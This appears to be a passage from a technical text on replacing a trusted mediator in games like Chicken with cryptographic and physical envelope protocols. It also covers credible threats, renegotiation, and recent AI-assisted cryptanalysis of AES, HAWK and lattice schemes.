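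Assigning the roles correctly does not protect a player from such flaws. In the small example with modulus 23, the Preparer could not tell whether the ciphertext (16, 13) came from position 2 with exponent 4 or from position 3 with exponent 9. If a faulty random number generator let him predict that the Chooser would use exponent 4, he would know that the Chooser had picked position 2 and would yield, so he could dare and get 5. The bounded player's statistical protection holds against any amount of computing, but only if his own software follows the protocol.

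A post on DEV Community describes how an AI model found a gap in the security proof of a published cryptographic construction. The proof needed certain values to agree always, but the construction made them agree only with high probability, so an attacker could search the possible random values for an exception. According to the post, two outside experts confirmed the gap. The Dodis–Halevi–Rabin protocol would have the same weakness if the Preparer's encryption bound him for almost all random numbers but not all, because he chooses these numbers himself. An unbounded Preparer could search for one that lets him open the same encryption in two ways.

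### Faster attacks on cryptographic schemes

AI systems have also found new mathematical attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic reported two found by Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had done most of the work autonomously. The two attacks achieve their speedups in different ways, and a designer would have to respond to each differently.

One attack is on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher that repeats the same scrambling step for ten rounds when the key has 128 bits. The model attacked a seven-round version, which cryptographers study to judge the full cipher's safety margin. Earlier attacks had to try 256 values at one stage. The model found a way to compare data that gives the same answer for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try them. Each comparison takes more work, but the overall gain is still a factor of 200 to 800. The attack remains impractical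 because it requires the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, and it does not work on the full cipher.

A constant factor like this is easy to offset. If each additional bit of security doubles the work of an attack, ten more bits multiply that work by 1,024, which is also enough to offset an opponent whose only advantage is having 800 times as many computers.

The other attack weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US government standard. HAWK relies on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the model found a previously unexploited symmetry in its lattice. This reduced the expected work to recover a secret key in the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. Longer keys are still impractical to attack. The work still grows exponentially with key length, but the growth is so much slower that HAWK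 would need keys twice as long for the same security. According to Birch, the designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme.

The attack on HAWK took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in computing fees. The researcher who guided the model was not an expert in lattice cryptography. The evidence for the HAWK attack is stronger than for the attack on AES, because Anthropic could run the whole HAWK attack and check whether it recovered the key. The AES attack requires far too much computation to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

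An efficient attack on the underlying problem would be more serious than either, because longer keys would give little or no protection. Researchers have found such attacks on new schemes without help from AI. One broke SIKE, a candidate in an earlier round of standardisation, in an hour on a laptop. The assumptions behind ElGamal and Goldwasser–Micali encryption have withstood decades of study on ordinary computers.

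Goldwasser–Micali encryption fails if an attacker can factor its modulus. Birch reports that AI coding agents helped to factor an 862-bit number in September 2026 and an 896-bit number sixteen days later. The agents adapted a known algorithm to run on many graphics processors and used no new mathematics. A Preparer should therefore avoid a modulus of this size, but these results do not threaten the 2,048-bit keys in common use.

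### What a fixed key length leaves open

Asymptotic security only describes what happens as keys grow. Suppose an attack succeeds with certainty on keys of up to 1,000 bits and with probability 2^(1000 − k) on longer keys of k bits. This probability is negligible by the definition given earlier, but a player with a 1,000-bit key has no protection. Conversely, an attack that takes k²⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but with a 2,048-bit key it would need 2²²⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could perform.

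Gradwohl and colleagues also point out that, for any single conversation, there is a short program that breaks the encryption at once because the answer is already written into it. Their definition therefore assumes that a player chooses his program before the game starts and cannot change it. Security then depends on how often that program succeeds over many possible keys.

At a fixed key length, the risk depends on how much work the opponent can do before the moves. If he can try 2⁷⁰ keys in that time and there are 2⁷³ equally likely ones, he finds the right one with probability 1/8. This is below the threshold of 1/7, so a key three bits longer than he can search is enough to make the protocol better for the Preparer than a fair lottery. Adding another twenty bits takes little extra work, so the main uncertainty is whether the opponent knows a better attack than trying keys.

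A result that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 shows that an asymptotically faster algorithm can be much slower in practice. An unreleased research version of Claude found a quantum algorithm for problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards designed to withstand quantum computers. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), the company says the algorithm is faster than earlier methods only for keys much larger than those in use. At real key sizes it is much slower. Anthropic nevertheless has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, which both standards rely on.

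*AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that a panel of cryptographers estimated the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the lowest security levels. The panel found no new attack for conventional computers. A computer program had checked the proofs against formal statements of the results, but only AI models had compared those statements with the papers. No human mathematicians had independently checked the proofs.

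### Quantum computers

A large quantum computer would break both encryption schemes that Dodis and colleagues propose. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm solves factoring and discrete logarithms in polynomial time on such a machine, so a player who owns one counts as unbounded here even if he cannot solve other hard problems. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that a machine with fewer than a million imperfect quantum bits could factor a 2,048-bit number in less than a week.

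No such machine is available, and Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that experts expect quantum computers to remain in research laboratories for years. Governments are replacing these schemes because an attacker can wait a week, or ten years, to read a stored message. But in a game where the players publish a fresh key and act within the hour, an attack that takes several days would come too late, even with such a machine. Faster machines would remove this protection.

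If the Chooser might have a quantum computer, the Preparer can use encryption based on a problem that resists known quantum attacks. This encryption must still be committing and must let the Chooser re-randomise ciphertexts without leaving a trace. The players could also run a general secure protocol based on such a problem.

### Attacks that nobody has published

The public record may understate what the strongest AI systems can do. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies said that AI companies had told them of new findings that affect the security of some current cryptographic systems. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, as Matishak and Martin report, and did not name the systems. National Security Agency guidance issued at the same time still suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap where an upgrade is not yet possible. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company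 Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal", according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

An opponent with an attack also has a reason to keep it secret. Birch compares such an opponent with British intelligence in 1917, which had broken a German code and disguised how it had obtained a decoded telegram so that Germany would keep using the code. A Chooser who breaks the encryption in Chicken doesn't need a disguise, because the Preparer hears C and sees the Chooser dare, which happens in a third of honest draws.

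A long fresh key, tested software and a short time limit should keep p far below 1/7 if the opponent is limited to published methods. The evidence doesn't support such a low figure for the developer of a leading AI system, or for the system itself, because they would be the first to know of an unpublished attack. If only one player is such a developer or system, that player should be the Preparer. If both are, the protocol is worthwhile only if the Preparer still puts p below the threshold.

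## Checking that the threats behind the protocol are credible

The protocols described so far deter cheating with minimax punishment, which works only if the players believe the punishment would be carried out. When one player stops communicating, the other still has to choose an action, and he will punish only if that is in his interest. A threat is empty if the player who makes it would not carry it out once the other ignored it. A Nash equilibrium can depend on empty threats, because neither player has to carry them out as long as both follow the equilibrium.

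In Chicken the threat is credible because the column player punishes by daring, which is his part of the Nash equilibrium (C,D) and gives him a payoff of 5. In other games, carrying out the punishment can leave the punisher much worse off, so a designer has to check that the threat is credible.

### Why subgame perfection does not carry over

Game theorists usually rule out empty threats with subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history of play. When computationally bounded players exchange encrypted messages, this requirement rejects almost all strategies. As noted earlier, for any single conversation some short program already contains the answer. In the small ElGamal example, a program containing the secret exponent 7 decrypts the list, so once the Preparer has published his key, obeying is no longer the Chooser's best reply.

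Gradwohl and colleagues consider a weaker requirement, that no fixed program should do better than the prescribed strategy except after a small share of histories. They use a variant of the one-way permutation game to show that this requirement allows empty threats. As before, the first player picks x and sends f(x), and the second answers with z. If both choose the string 0, each gets 2. If exactly one of them does, each gets −2. Otherwise the second player wins 1 from the first if z = x and loses 1 to him if not.

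Suppose both players pick at random among the strings other than 0. The first player then gets almost 1, and the strategies pass the weaker test because the history f(0) never occurs. But the first player could send f(0). The second player can compute f(0), so he would recognise it and answer 0, which gives him 2, while any other answer gives him −2. The first player would then get 2 instead of almost 1. Only the second player's empty threat to answer at random kept the first player from sending f(0).

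### Threat-free equilibrium

Gradwohl and colleagues' solution starts from the fact that suboptimal play is often harmless. For example, the Preparer is not harmed if the Chooser fails to decrypt the list. When a player plays suboptimally, it matters only if the other player could gain by provoking him into playing better.

A threat-free Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no player faces a threat at any point. Threats are defined backwards from the last message. A player faces a threat at some point if he could change his move there and get more than he would by sticking to the plan, given that neither player faces a threat later on.

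Cryptography requires three adjustments to the definition. The player's gain must exceed a small tolerance ε. The definition must apply to whole rounds of messages, because threats smaller than ε at many histories could add up to more than ε. The player must also gain in every threat-free continuation, since he cannot choose which one the players will follow.

At any given key length, a program can have any answer built in, so the definition must also say which programs count as bounded. For each key length and each ε, Gradwohl and colleagues admit only programs that gain at most ε by breaking the cryptography at that length. Every polynomial-time program meets this condition once the keys are long enough.

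They then build a protocol that is threat-free for lotteries over Nash equilibria, provided that no other such lottery gives both players more. In Chicken, the lotteries that meet this condition are those between (D,C) and (C,D), including the fair one, which pays 3 to each player. The protocol is the earlier coin flip, in which the first player commits and the second answers, but it uses strings instead of bits so that the result can select any Nash equilibrium from a list. If a player stops, the two play the Nash equilibrium that is worst for that player.

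The first player knows the result before he opens his commitment. If it is (C,D), he gets 1 whether or not he opens it, so he gains nothing by refusing. The condition that no lottery is better for both players rules out a subtler deviation, in which the first player invites the second to switch to an alternative they both prefer.

Because the commitment is perfectly binding, the proof puts no limit on the first player's programs. An unbounded player should therefore again be the one who commits. But the result covers only convex-hull payoffs, so it leaves open whether credible threats can support the payoff of 10/3 that makes a mediator worth replacing.

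### The worst-Nash test

Hubáček and colleagues answer this with a test that a designer can apply to the payoff table. Let wᵢ be player i's payoff in the Nash equilibrium that is worst for him. For the first player, every recommendation a that he may hear must satisfy

Σ_b p(b | a) · u₁(a, b) ≥ w₁,

and the matching condition must hold for the second player. If a payoff pair can come from a protocol without empty threats, some correlated equilibrium with the same payoffs passes the test. Conversely, if oblivious transfer exists, the players can implement every correlated equilibrium that passes. They draw the actions by secure computation and punish a cheater with his worst Nash equilibrium.

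The mediator's distribution in Chicken passes the test. Each player's worst Nash payoff is 1, while his expected payoff is 2.5 after hearing C and 5 after hearing D. Every correlated equilibrium of Chicken passes, because the worst Nash payoff equals the minimax payoff, and no recommendation in a correlated equilibrium gives a player an expected payoff below his minimax payoff. A correlated equilibrium can fail only in games where some player's worst Nash payoff is higher than his minimax payoff.

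To show that a distribution passes, a designer can use as a punishment any Nash equilibrium that gives the cheater no more than his least valuable recommendation does. It need not be the worst equilibrium, which helps in large games, where, as Hubáček and Yeo note, Nash equilibria are hard even to approximate. Showing that a distribution fails is harder, because it requires a lower bound on a player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium.

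### A game that fails the test

Hubáček and colleagues give a recipe for games in which both players would like a mediator but cannot replace him with credible threats. This example follows it with small numbers:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | b₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |
| a₂ | −10, −10 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| a₃ | 3, 0 | −10, −10 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| a₄ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2.2, 2.2 |

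The mediator draws (a₁,b₁), (a₁,b₂) and (a₂,b₂) with probability 11/36 each, and (a₂,b₃), (a₃,b₁) and (a₃,b₃) with probability 1/36 each. He never draws a pair that has a payoff of −10 or includes a fourth action.

| Recommendation | Probability | Payoff from obeying | Payoff from the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 22/36 | 2.5 | 1 |
| a₂ | 12/36 | 23/12 ≈ 1.92 | 23/12 |
| a₃ | 2/36 | 1.5 | 1 |
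| b₁ | 12/36 | 2.75 | 1 |
| b₂ | 22/36 | 2.5 | 1 |
| b₃ | 2/36 | 1.5 | 1 |

Neither player gains by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium. The row player's average payoff is 81/36 = 2.25, and the column player's is 91/36, or about 2.53.

The only Nash equilibrium is (a₄,b₄), which gives each player 2.2. Suppose that both players sometimes use one of their first three actions. When the opponent plays his fourth action, a player's first three actions all give the same payoff, so only the opponent's first three actions affect the choice among them. The players' behaviour within the top left part of the table must then be a Nash equilibrium of that smaller game. The smaller game has only one equilibrium, because its best replies run in a cycle. If a player leaves out one of his three actions, one of the other's actions becomes strictly worse than another, so the other drops it too,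 and this continues until no equilibrium is possible. In the one equilibrium, the players use their actions with probabilities 133/421, 131/421 and 157/421, and each gets about −2.16. But a player's fourth action always gives him at least 1, so both would abandon the first three. Therefore at least one player uses only his fourth action, and the other's best reply is to do the same.

Both players prefer the mediator's 2.25 and 2.53 to 2.2, but the recommendation a₂ is worth only 1.92, and a₃ and b₃ only 1.5, so the distribution fails the test. Every other correlated equilibrium except (a₄,b₄) fails too. Any that recommends a₂ fails because a₂ never yields more than 2. If the mediator never recommends a₂, the column player has no reason to play b₂. Without b₂, the row player has no reason to play a₁, and then b₁, a₃ and b₃ are ruled out in turn. Credible threats therefore leave the players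 with 2.2.

If the payoff for a mismatch were above 1.5 instead of 1, a player who heard a₃ or b₃ would do better by playing his fourth action, and the distribution would no longer be a correlated equilibrium. If it were below −2.16, the smaller game's bad equilibrium would remain an equilibrium and could serve as a punishment. Hubáček and colleagues also use a low mismatch payoff in an example with larger numbers on their slides, where a mismatch gives −25 and a match gives 9.

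The Dodis–Halevi–Rabin protocol still gives a computational Nash equilibrium here, because every recommendation is worth more than the minimax level of 1. The column player can hold the row player to 1 by playing b₃. But if the row player stops the conversation and plays a₄, the column player gets 1 from b₃ and 2.2 from b₄, so the row player has little reason to expect b₃.

### How a player escapes a bad recommendation

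A player can also exploit an empty threat without stopping early. Suppose the row player completes the protocol and receives the advice a₂. Just before the players move, he sends the column player his entire view of the conversation, including his advice and private coin tosses, and then plays a₄.

The row player has to show his view as well as propose the fourth actions, because the column player could ignore a proposal alone and both could go on obeying the advice. Once his view is public, the row player's action can depend only on what the column player also knows and on fresh coin tosses. The two actions are then independent given what both know, and independent actions that are best replies to each other form a Nash equilibrium. A stable continuation therefore gives the row player at least his worst Nash payoff, so here he gets at least 2.2 instead of 1.92.

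The problem also affects the column player's behavior. If he expects the row player to reveal a₂ and a₃, he can infer from silence that the row player heard a₁. A column player who heard b₂ would then switch to b₁ and get 3 instead of 2, the row player would respond with a₃, and the arrangement would break down.

Hubáček and colleagues use this deviation to reject two plausible remedies. The first applies when only one player has bad recommendations. The protocol can give that player his advice last, so that he cannot stop the other player from getting advice, but he can still show his view after learning his own advice. The second remedy is gradual release, in which the players reveal their advice bit by bit so that neither gets far ahead. It fails because the deviation comes after both players know their advice in full.

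Gradwohl and colleagues point out that the possible gain from cheating in gradual-release protocols shrinks as the number of rounds grows but does not become negligible. Many of these schemes also assume that the players have similar computing power, because otherwise a much faster player could find the last few bits by trial and error and then stop.

The argument requires that the players can still talk after the protocol ends. Hubáček and colleagues assume this in their model because nobody can guarantee on a real network that the conversation is over. If the players could end communication as soon as the second player received his advice, he could never speak after hearing a bad recommendation, and only the first player's recommendations would need to pass the check. The example would still fail, because both players have recommendations that do not pass.

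### Threats between players of unequal power

Unlimited computing power does not make a player's threats more credible. The punishments are ordinary actions such as daring, which a bounded player can carry out as easily as an unbounded one, and computing power does not commit a player to an action he will regret. The worst-Nash test therefore applies unchanged when one player is unbounded.

A computationally unbounded Chooser can read the encrypted list, so a promise not to read it is not credible. A bounded Chooser does not need to make that promise, because he cannot read the list.

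Unequal power also affects whether a revealed view is convincing. In the Dodis–Halevi–Rabin protocol with ElGamal encryption, the Preparer can prove what he heard by handing over his secret key. The public key determines the secret key, so even an unbounded Preparer cannot produce a false one. The Chooser can reveal his position and the exponent he used to re-randomise the ciphertext, but the small example shows that two different answers can fit the same ciphertext. If the modulus is large, a bounded Chooser cannot compute a false answer that fits, so the Preparer can believe him. An unbounded Chooser could compute one. The recommended assignment makes the unbounded player the Preparer, so both players can reveal their advice convincingly, and both players' recommendations have to pass the test.

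If they do, the players can replace minimax punishment with the worst Nash equilibrium. Obeying any recommendation still gives a player at least as high a payoff as being punished, so the earlier argument for a one-sided equilibrium still holds. The result is plausibly also free of empty threats, but this would extend the two theorems above, neither of which covers an unbounded player outside the convex hull.

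In Chicken, the punisher gets 5, which is more than the 10/3 he gets from an honest run, so each player would benefit from an excuse to punish the other. Only an event that both can see should therefore trigger the punishment. The checks in the Dodis–Halevi–Rabin protocol meet this condition because they use only exchanged messages and either player can repeat them. A missing message does not, since only the sender knows whether he sent it. The players should agree beforehand how to handle network failures, for instance by resending messages through a channel that both can monitor.

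### Breaks that leave no trace

A player can punish a deviation only if he detects it before he moves. If an unbounded Chooser follows every step of the protocol but also decrypts the Preparer's advice, his messages have exactly the same distribution as an honest Chooser's, so the Preparer cannot detect the decryption or punish it.

A Chooser who steers the draw leaves a faint trace, because the Preparer then always hears C. In an honest run he hears C two times in three, so a single run tells him little. The outcome is also weak evidence. Suppose he gave a probability of 1/7 to the possibility that the Chooser can steer the draw. After he hears C and sees the Chooser dare, which an honest draw produces a third of the time, this probability rises to

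(1/7) / (1/7 + 6/7 · 1/3) = 1/3.

By then the game is over. Even if the Preparer were certain of the break before the players moved, he could not credibly punish it, because yielding is still his best reply to a Chooser who dares.

The Preparer could try to punish in advance by sometimes daring when he hears C. If he does so with probability δ, a Chooser who knows that the Preparer's advice was C expects 5(1 − δ) from daring and 4(1 − δ) + δ from yielding. The Chooser does better by daring unless δ is at least 1/2. But at δ = 1/2 the Preparer is daring half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, and has given up the benefit of the mediator.

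The Preparer can detect cheating more reliably over many games, because chance is less likely to explain a repeated pattern. Five honest draws all produce (C,D) with probability 1/243. If the Chooser only reads the advice, the Preparer can look for a run in which the two players never yield in the same game. This happens by chance in about 1.7% of honest runs of ten games.

A careful Chooser will cheat rarely. In 100 honest games, (C,D) occurs about 33 times, with a standard deviation of 4.7. If the Chooser steers 14 randomly chosen games, he raises the expected count by about 9, or two standard deviations, which may still look like luck. He gains about 23 on top of the 333 he would expect from honest play. In 10,000 games he could steer about 141 and again raise the count by two standard deviations, gaining 235 on top of 33,333. His gain per game thus shrinks as one over the square root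 of the number of games. This limits the harm only if the Preparer would act on the evidence, for instance by moving to a fair lottery that the Chooser cannot force. A Preparer who does act on it will sometimes accuse an honest Chooser.

In a single game, the protocol must therefore ensure that players gain nothing from undetectable cheating, and it must use punishment only against cheating that both players can see. Making the unbounded player the Preparer achieves both, up to a negligible error.

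### When a player can propose a new plan

A threat can also fail because the players persuade each other not to carry it out. Gradwohl and colleagues assume that a player who has deviated will then play his part in the prescribed punishment, since the punishment is a Nash equilibrium and he has no reason to do otherwise. Pass and shelat (2011), in *Renegotiation-Safe Protocols*, object that a player may deviate to signal that he will go on deviating. In Chicken, a player who hears C and stops talking gives up 2.5. Stopping would make no sense if he expected to yield and get 1, so the other player may conclude that he intends to dare.

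Pass and shelat let a player whose turn it is propose new strategies for both players for the rest of the game. The proposal succeeds if it benefits the proposer and no later proposal can overturn it. A plan is renegotiation-safe if, judging before play begins, no player can expect to gain from such a proposal. Judging in advance avoids the problem of programs that have the answer hard-coded.

In Chicken, whoever sends the last message can propose the equilibrium in which he dares and the other yields. Nobody can make a counterproposal, and neither player gains by deviating alone from a Nash equilibrium, so both follow the proposal and he gets 5. If the players take turns, this is the only renegotiation-safe outcome, which rules out both the fair lottery and the mediator's payoffs. If both speak at once in the last round, no renegotiation-safe plan exists. Pass and shelat show that this can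 happen in games where the players disagree about which Nash equilibrium is best.

The disagreement with the worst-Nash test is about who selects the equilibrium after a deviation. A Chicken player who reveals that he heard C may end up with 5 or 1. The threat-free definition counts the deviation only if he gains in both cases, whereas Pass and shelat let him pick the equilibrium. Their assumption is strong here, because it requires the listener to accept a drop from 10/3 to 1 when he could just as well insist on the equilibrium that favours him. The assumption is more convincing in the failing game, where (a₄,b₄) is the only equilibrium left to propose.

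A player who is known to ignore every message outside the protocol avoids both problems. Pass and shelat use such non-negotiating players to make secret sharing work, where several people must pool their shares to recover a secret. In the failing game, the column player would benefit from being non-negotiating. When the row player is told a₂, the column player expects 35/12, or about 2.9, if both obey, but only 2.2 if he reads the row player's revelation and reacts to it. The row player must know in advance that the column player will ignore messages, because once a revelation has arrived, the column player wants to read it.

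Pass and shelat also warn against relying on renegotiation safety alone. A renegotiation-safe plan need not be a Nash equilibrium, since it may deter a secret deviation only because players fear that others will notice and renegotiate. They therefore recommend also requiring stability against secret deviations when these are hard to detect. Reading encrypted advice is clearly hard to detect, so fear of detection will not restrain an unbounded player who can do it.

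Deposits can also make punishment credible, because a smart contract carries it out whatever the players then prefer. Hubáček and Yeo prove that their deposit scheme is renegotiation-safe and subgame perfect if no change to any action pair the contract recommends, or to the lottery as a whole, would help one player without hurting the other. Because the advice is public, a player can cheat in the game itself only by taking an action that visibly differs from it.

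A player could also use binding threats for extortion. He could set up a second contract that commits him to making the other player lose her deposit unless she pays him. Hubáček and Yeo find that their scheme is safe from this in a single game if every recommended pair of actions gives both players the same payoff, assuming that the players' identities are known and that courts can penalise extortion. In Chicken, this condition restricts the contract to recommending (C,C).

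### Separating the strategy from the cryptography

These analyses mix two questions, whether the cryptography holds and whether the players want to follow the plan. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2015) separates them. It starts from an ordinary finite game in which a player cannot tell certain histories apart, for instance because a card lies face down. A computational game represents this game if it has essentially the same structure, except that computational hardness may be the only thing preventing a bounded player from telling the histories apart.

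They prove that every Nash equilibrium of the finite game corresponds to a computational Nash equilibrium of the computational game, and that the same holds for sequential equilibrium. Sequential equilibrium is stricter because it requires each player's actions to be optimal at every point, given reasonable beliefs about what he has not seen. A designer can then look for empty threats in the finite game, while cryptographers handle the encryption.

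When one player is unbounded, the designer needs a different simple game, in which that player can see histories that only a computational assumption hid from him, but not those that are statistically hidden. If the unbounded player is the Preparer in the Dodis–Halevi–Rabin protocol, the game hardly changes, because he still can't see the Chooser's position. If he is the Chooser, the designer must let him see the Preparer's whole list before he picks from it.

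## Ballot boxes and envelopes in place of hard problems

An unbounded player can break any encryption, but computing power won't help him read what is inside a sealed paper envelope. Players who can meet in person can therefore replace the mediator with envelopes and a shuffling machine, without relying on a hard problem or knowing which of them has more computing power.

### Three large envelopes

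In Chicken, the protocol takes ten operations, not counting the players reading their advice. An operator carries out each one in full view of both players, so one of them can be the operator.

1. The operator prepares three pairs of small envelopes. The slips inside read C and C, C and D, and D and C. The first envelope of each pair is for the row player and the second for the column player.
2. He seals each pair in a large envelope and keeps the two in order.
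3. A machine like those that draw lottery numbers shuffles the three large envelopes.
4. The operator opens the large envelope that comes out first and destroys the other two unopened.
5. Each player takes his small envelope and reads the slip in private.

Each cell comes up with probability 1/3, and each player learns only his own action, so the players get exactly what the mediator would have given them.

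The protocol depends on four physical properties. The envelopes must be opaque, since a row player who could read both slips would on average gain 1/3 and make the column player lose 1. They must show any tampering, or a player could exchange his opponent's D for a C. They must look alike, because a scratch on the large envelope with (C,C) would identify it. It must also be impossible to follow an envelope through the shuffle. In addition, the operator must destroy the leftover envelopes. If a row player who has heard C finds (C,D) among them, he knows that the column player has heard C too, so he dares.

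None of this depends on the players' computing power. An unbounded player can decrypt a ciphertext by search, but a sealed envelope looks the same whatever the slip inside says, so no search can reveal its contents. Izmalkov, Micali and Lepinski point out in *Rational Secure Computation and Ideal Mechanism Design* (2005) that elections have always relied on this, since a ballot box tallies secret votes no matter how much computing power the cheaters have.

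The convex-hull limit for two unbounded players does not apply here either, because the shuffle adds randomness beyond the players' own coin tosses. It gives each player one of two related slips and leaves no transcript from which either player could work out the other's slip.

The same method reproduces any correlated equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions. For (3.1,3.1), the operator fills 20 large envelopes, two with (C,C) and nine with each of the other pairs. Nobody can halt the protocol after reading his advice, so the players don't need a punishment to deter that. If they also cannot talk between reading and acting, empty threats are no longer a problem.

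Two players who distrust the machine can shuffle by hand. The row player reorders the large envelopes inside a box where nobody can see the order, and then the column player does the same. Each knows only his own reordering, so a random shuffle by either one hides the result from the other. The box must prevent them from swapping an envelope for a forged one.

In practice, the four properties hold only approximately, and an opponent with more computing power may also have better cameras. Suppose that in a fraction q of games he can tell which pair the operator has drawn. He profits only when the pair is (C,C), so he gains q/3 on average and the other player loses q. The other player then expects 10/3 − q. If q is below 1/3, this is still more than the 3 he would expect from a fair lottery. The same threshold applies when a Chooser can read the Preparer's advice but cannot influence the draw.

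### Computing with rows of five envelopes

Three large envelopes are enough because the mediator's list has three entries. If he recommended some pair only once in a million draws, the operator would have to fill about a million envelopes. *Perfect Implementation* (Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali, 2010) avoids long lists by computing with hidden bits.

A row of five small envelopes containing the numbers 1 to 5 represents a bit. The order 1 2 3 4 5 stands for 0, and the order 1 2 4 5 3 stands for 1. The operator performs four operations on these rows in public without revealing anything about the bits. COIN creates a random bit, NOT reverses a bit, DUPLICATE copies a bit, and AND combines two bits into one that is 1 only if both are 1.

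COIN is the three-envelope protocol with two large envelopes. The operator puts a row of five small envelopes for 0 in one and a row of five for 1 in the other, has the large envelopes shuffled, destroys one and opens the other. The small envelopes inside stay sealed, so nobody knows which bit they hold.

NOT shows how an operator can change a bit that he cannot see.

1. He swaps the fourth and fifth envelopes of the row.
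2. Below it, he openly makes a second row with the numbers 1 2 4 3 5.
3. He puts each upper envelope into a large envelope together with the one below it. The machine shuffles the five large envelopes, and he opens them and lays the pairs out again as columns.
4. He opens the upper row.
5. He rearranges the columns so that the upper numbers run from 1 to 5. The lower row, which is still sealed, holds the reversed bit.

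| | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Row at the start | 1 2 3 4 5 | 1 2 4 5 3 |
| Upper row after the swap | 1 2 3 5 4 | 1 2 4 3 5 |
| Lower row | 1 2 4 3 5 | 1 2 4 3 5 |
| Lower row after sorting by the upper row | 1 2 4 5 3 | 1 2 3 4 5 |

For example, if the bit is 0, the third column has a 3 above a 4, the fourth a 5 above a 3, and the fifth a 4 above a 5. After the columns are sorted by their top numbers, the lower row ends in 4, 5, 3 and stands for 1.

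After the shuffle, the players see only the numbers in the upper row. All 120 possible orders are equally likely whether the bit was 0 or 1, so the players learn nothing about the bit from the opened numbers.

This version takes 15 operations. The version by Izmalkov and colleagues takes 56, because they build NOT from a general routine that combines any two hidden rows. That routine first turns one row into its inverse, the rearrangement that undoes it. The operator can skip this step here because, after the swap, the upper row is its own inverse for either bit.

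DUPLICATE also works by shuffling and sorting. The operator makes the inverse of the hidden row and places two rows of 1 2 3 4 5, made openly, below it. He shuffles the columns of three, opens the top row and sorts the columns by it. This leaves two sealed copies of the original row.

AND relies on a trick that David Barrington published in 1986. It treats each row as an instruction for rearranging five objects, and 0 as the instruction to leave them alone. The operator first relabels the second of the two instructions, whatever the bits are, so that their order matters if both bits are 1. He then combines four instructions: carry out the first, carry out the second, undo the first, undo the second. These cancel if either bit is 0. If both are 1, they always leave the same rearrangement, which he converts into 1 2 4 5 3. The trick does not work with rows of four or fewer envelopes. AND takes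 309 operations, 216 of them for combining rows.

Any computation with a fixed number of steps can be broken down into these four operations, and a computation that uses c of them takes the operator at most 309c physical operations. For an event that should happen about once in a million draws, he can create 20 random bits and combine them with 19 ANDs. The result is 1 with probability 1/1,048,576, and the procedure takes 6,011 physical operations instead of a million envelopes.

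But coin tosses cannot produce a probability of exactly 1/3 in a fixed number of steps. With ten random bits, the operator can come close by drawing (C,C) with probability 340/1024 and each of the other two cells with probability 342/1024. This is a correlated equilibrium that gives each player about 3.332 instead of 3.333. To get exact thirds, he can start again whenever the AND of two random bits is 1, as in the protocol of Chaum and colleagues, but each attempt takes 384 operations. For Chicken, three large envelopes are a simpler way to get exact thirds.

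### A mediator whose work everyone can check

Izmalkov and colleagues developed their construction for a wider problem than correlated advice. Many arrangements, such as auctions, require a third party to collect secret inputs and compute an outcome from them. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the auctioneer opens the bids in private, bidders have to trust him to announce the right price, and those who don't may bid less than the item is worth to them. If he opens all bids in public, everyone can check the price, but everyone also learns what the others were willing to pay.

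A verifiable mediator who works on hidden bits avoids both problems. He performs only prescribed public actions and never learns the inputs. The players still have to trust him to perform those actions, but they can see whether he does.

With small inputs, a simple table achieves this too. The mediator lays out one sealed envelope for every combination of the two players' inputs, with the matching outcome inside. The first player secretly reorders the rows so that the row for his input comes first. The second player does the same with the columns, and the mediator then opens the envelope in the top left corner. With inputs of 150 bits, this table needs 2³⁰⁰ envelopes, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe, as Izmalkov and colleagues note. If the outcome takes 300 bit operations to compute, their construction needs at most 138,000 physical operations, including those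 that check the inputs.

They call such a procedure a perfect implementation if it is equivalent to the trusted mediator in three respects.

- Strategy: each player's possible strategies correspond one to one to those he has with the trusted mediator, and corresponding strategies lead to the same outcomes.
- Privacy: no group of players learns more about the others' inputs than the same group would learn with the trusted mediator.
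- Complexity: the number of physical operations is at most a constant multiple of the number of bit operations needed to compute the outcome.

Strategy equivalence is a much stronger requirement than the equilibrium notions used so far. The Dodis–Halevi–Rabin protocol guarantees that one equilibrium of the extended game has the right payoffs, but it gives the players many new strategies and may create other equilibria. A perfect implementation creates no new equilibria and gives groups of players no new way to collude.

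Players may put nonsense such as 2 2 2 3 3 into their envelopes, so the mediator tests each input row. He copies it, applies NOT to one copy, shuffles it with an unchanged copy, and opens both. If they show a 0 and a 1, the input was valid, and the random order hides which copy was reversed. Otherwise, everyone knows who cheated, and the others' inputs stay secret.

Perfect implementation in this sense covers arrangements that end when the mediator announces the outcome. But in Chicken, the players still act after they get their advice, and what they saw during the protocol can influence what they do.

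### A random bit that both players see

Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali, in *Verifiably Secure Devices* (2008), show the problem with a four-by-four game that contains Chicken in its lower right corner:

| | E | F | G or H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 0 | −∞ for both | −∞ for both |
| B | −∞ for both | 0, 100 | −∞ for both |
| C or D | −∞ for both | −∞ for both | Chicken |

In the Chicken part, C and G stand for yielding and D and H for daring, with the usual payoffs.

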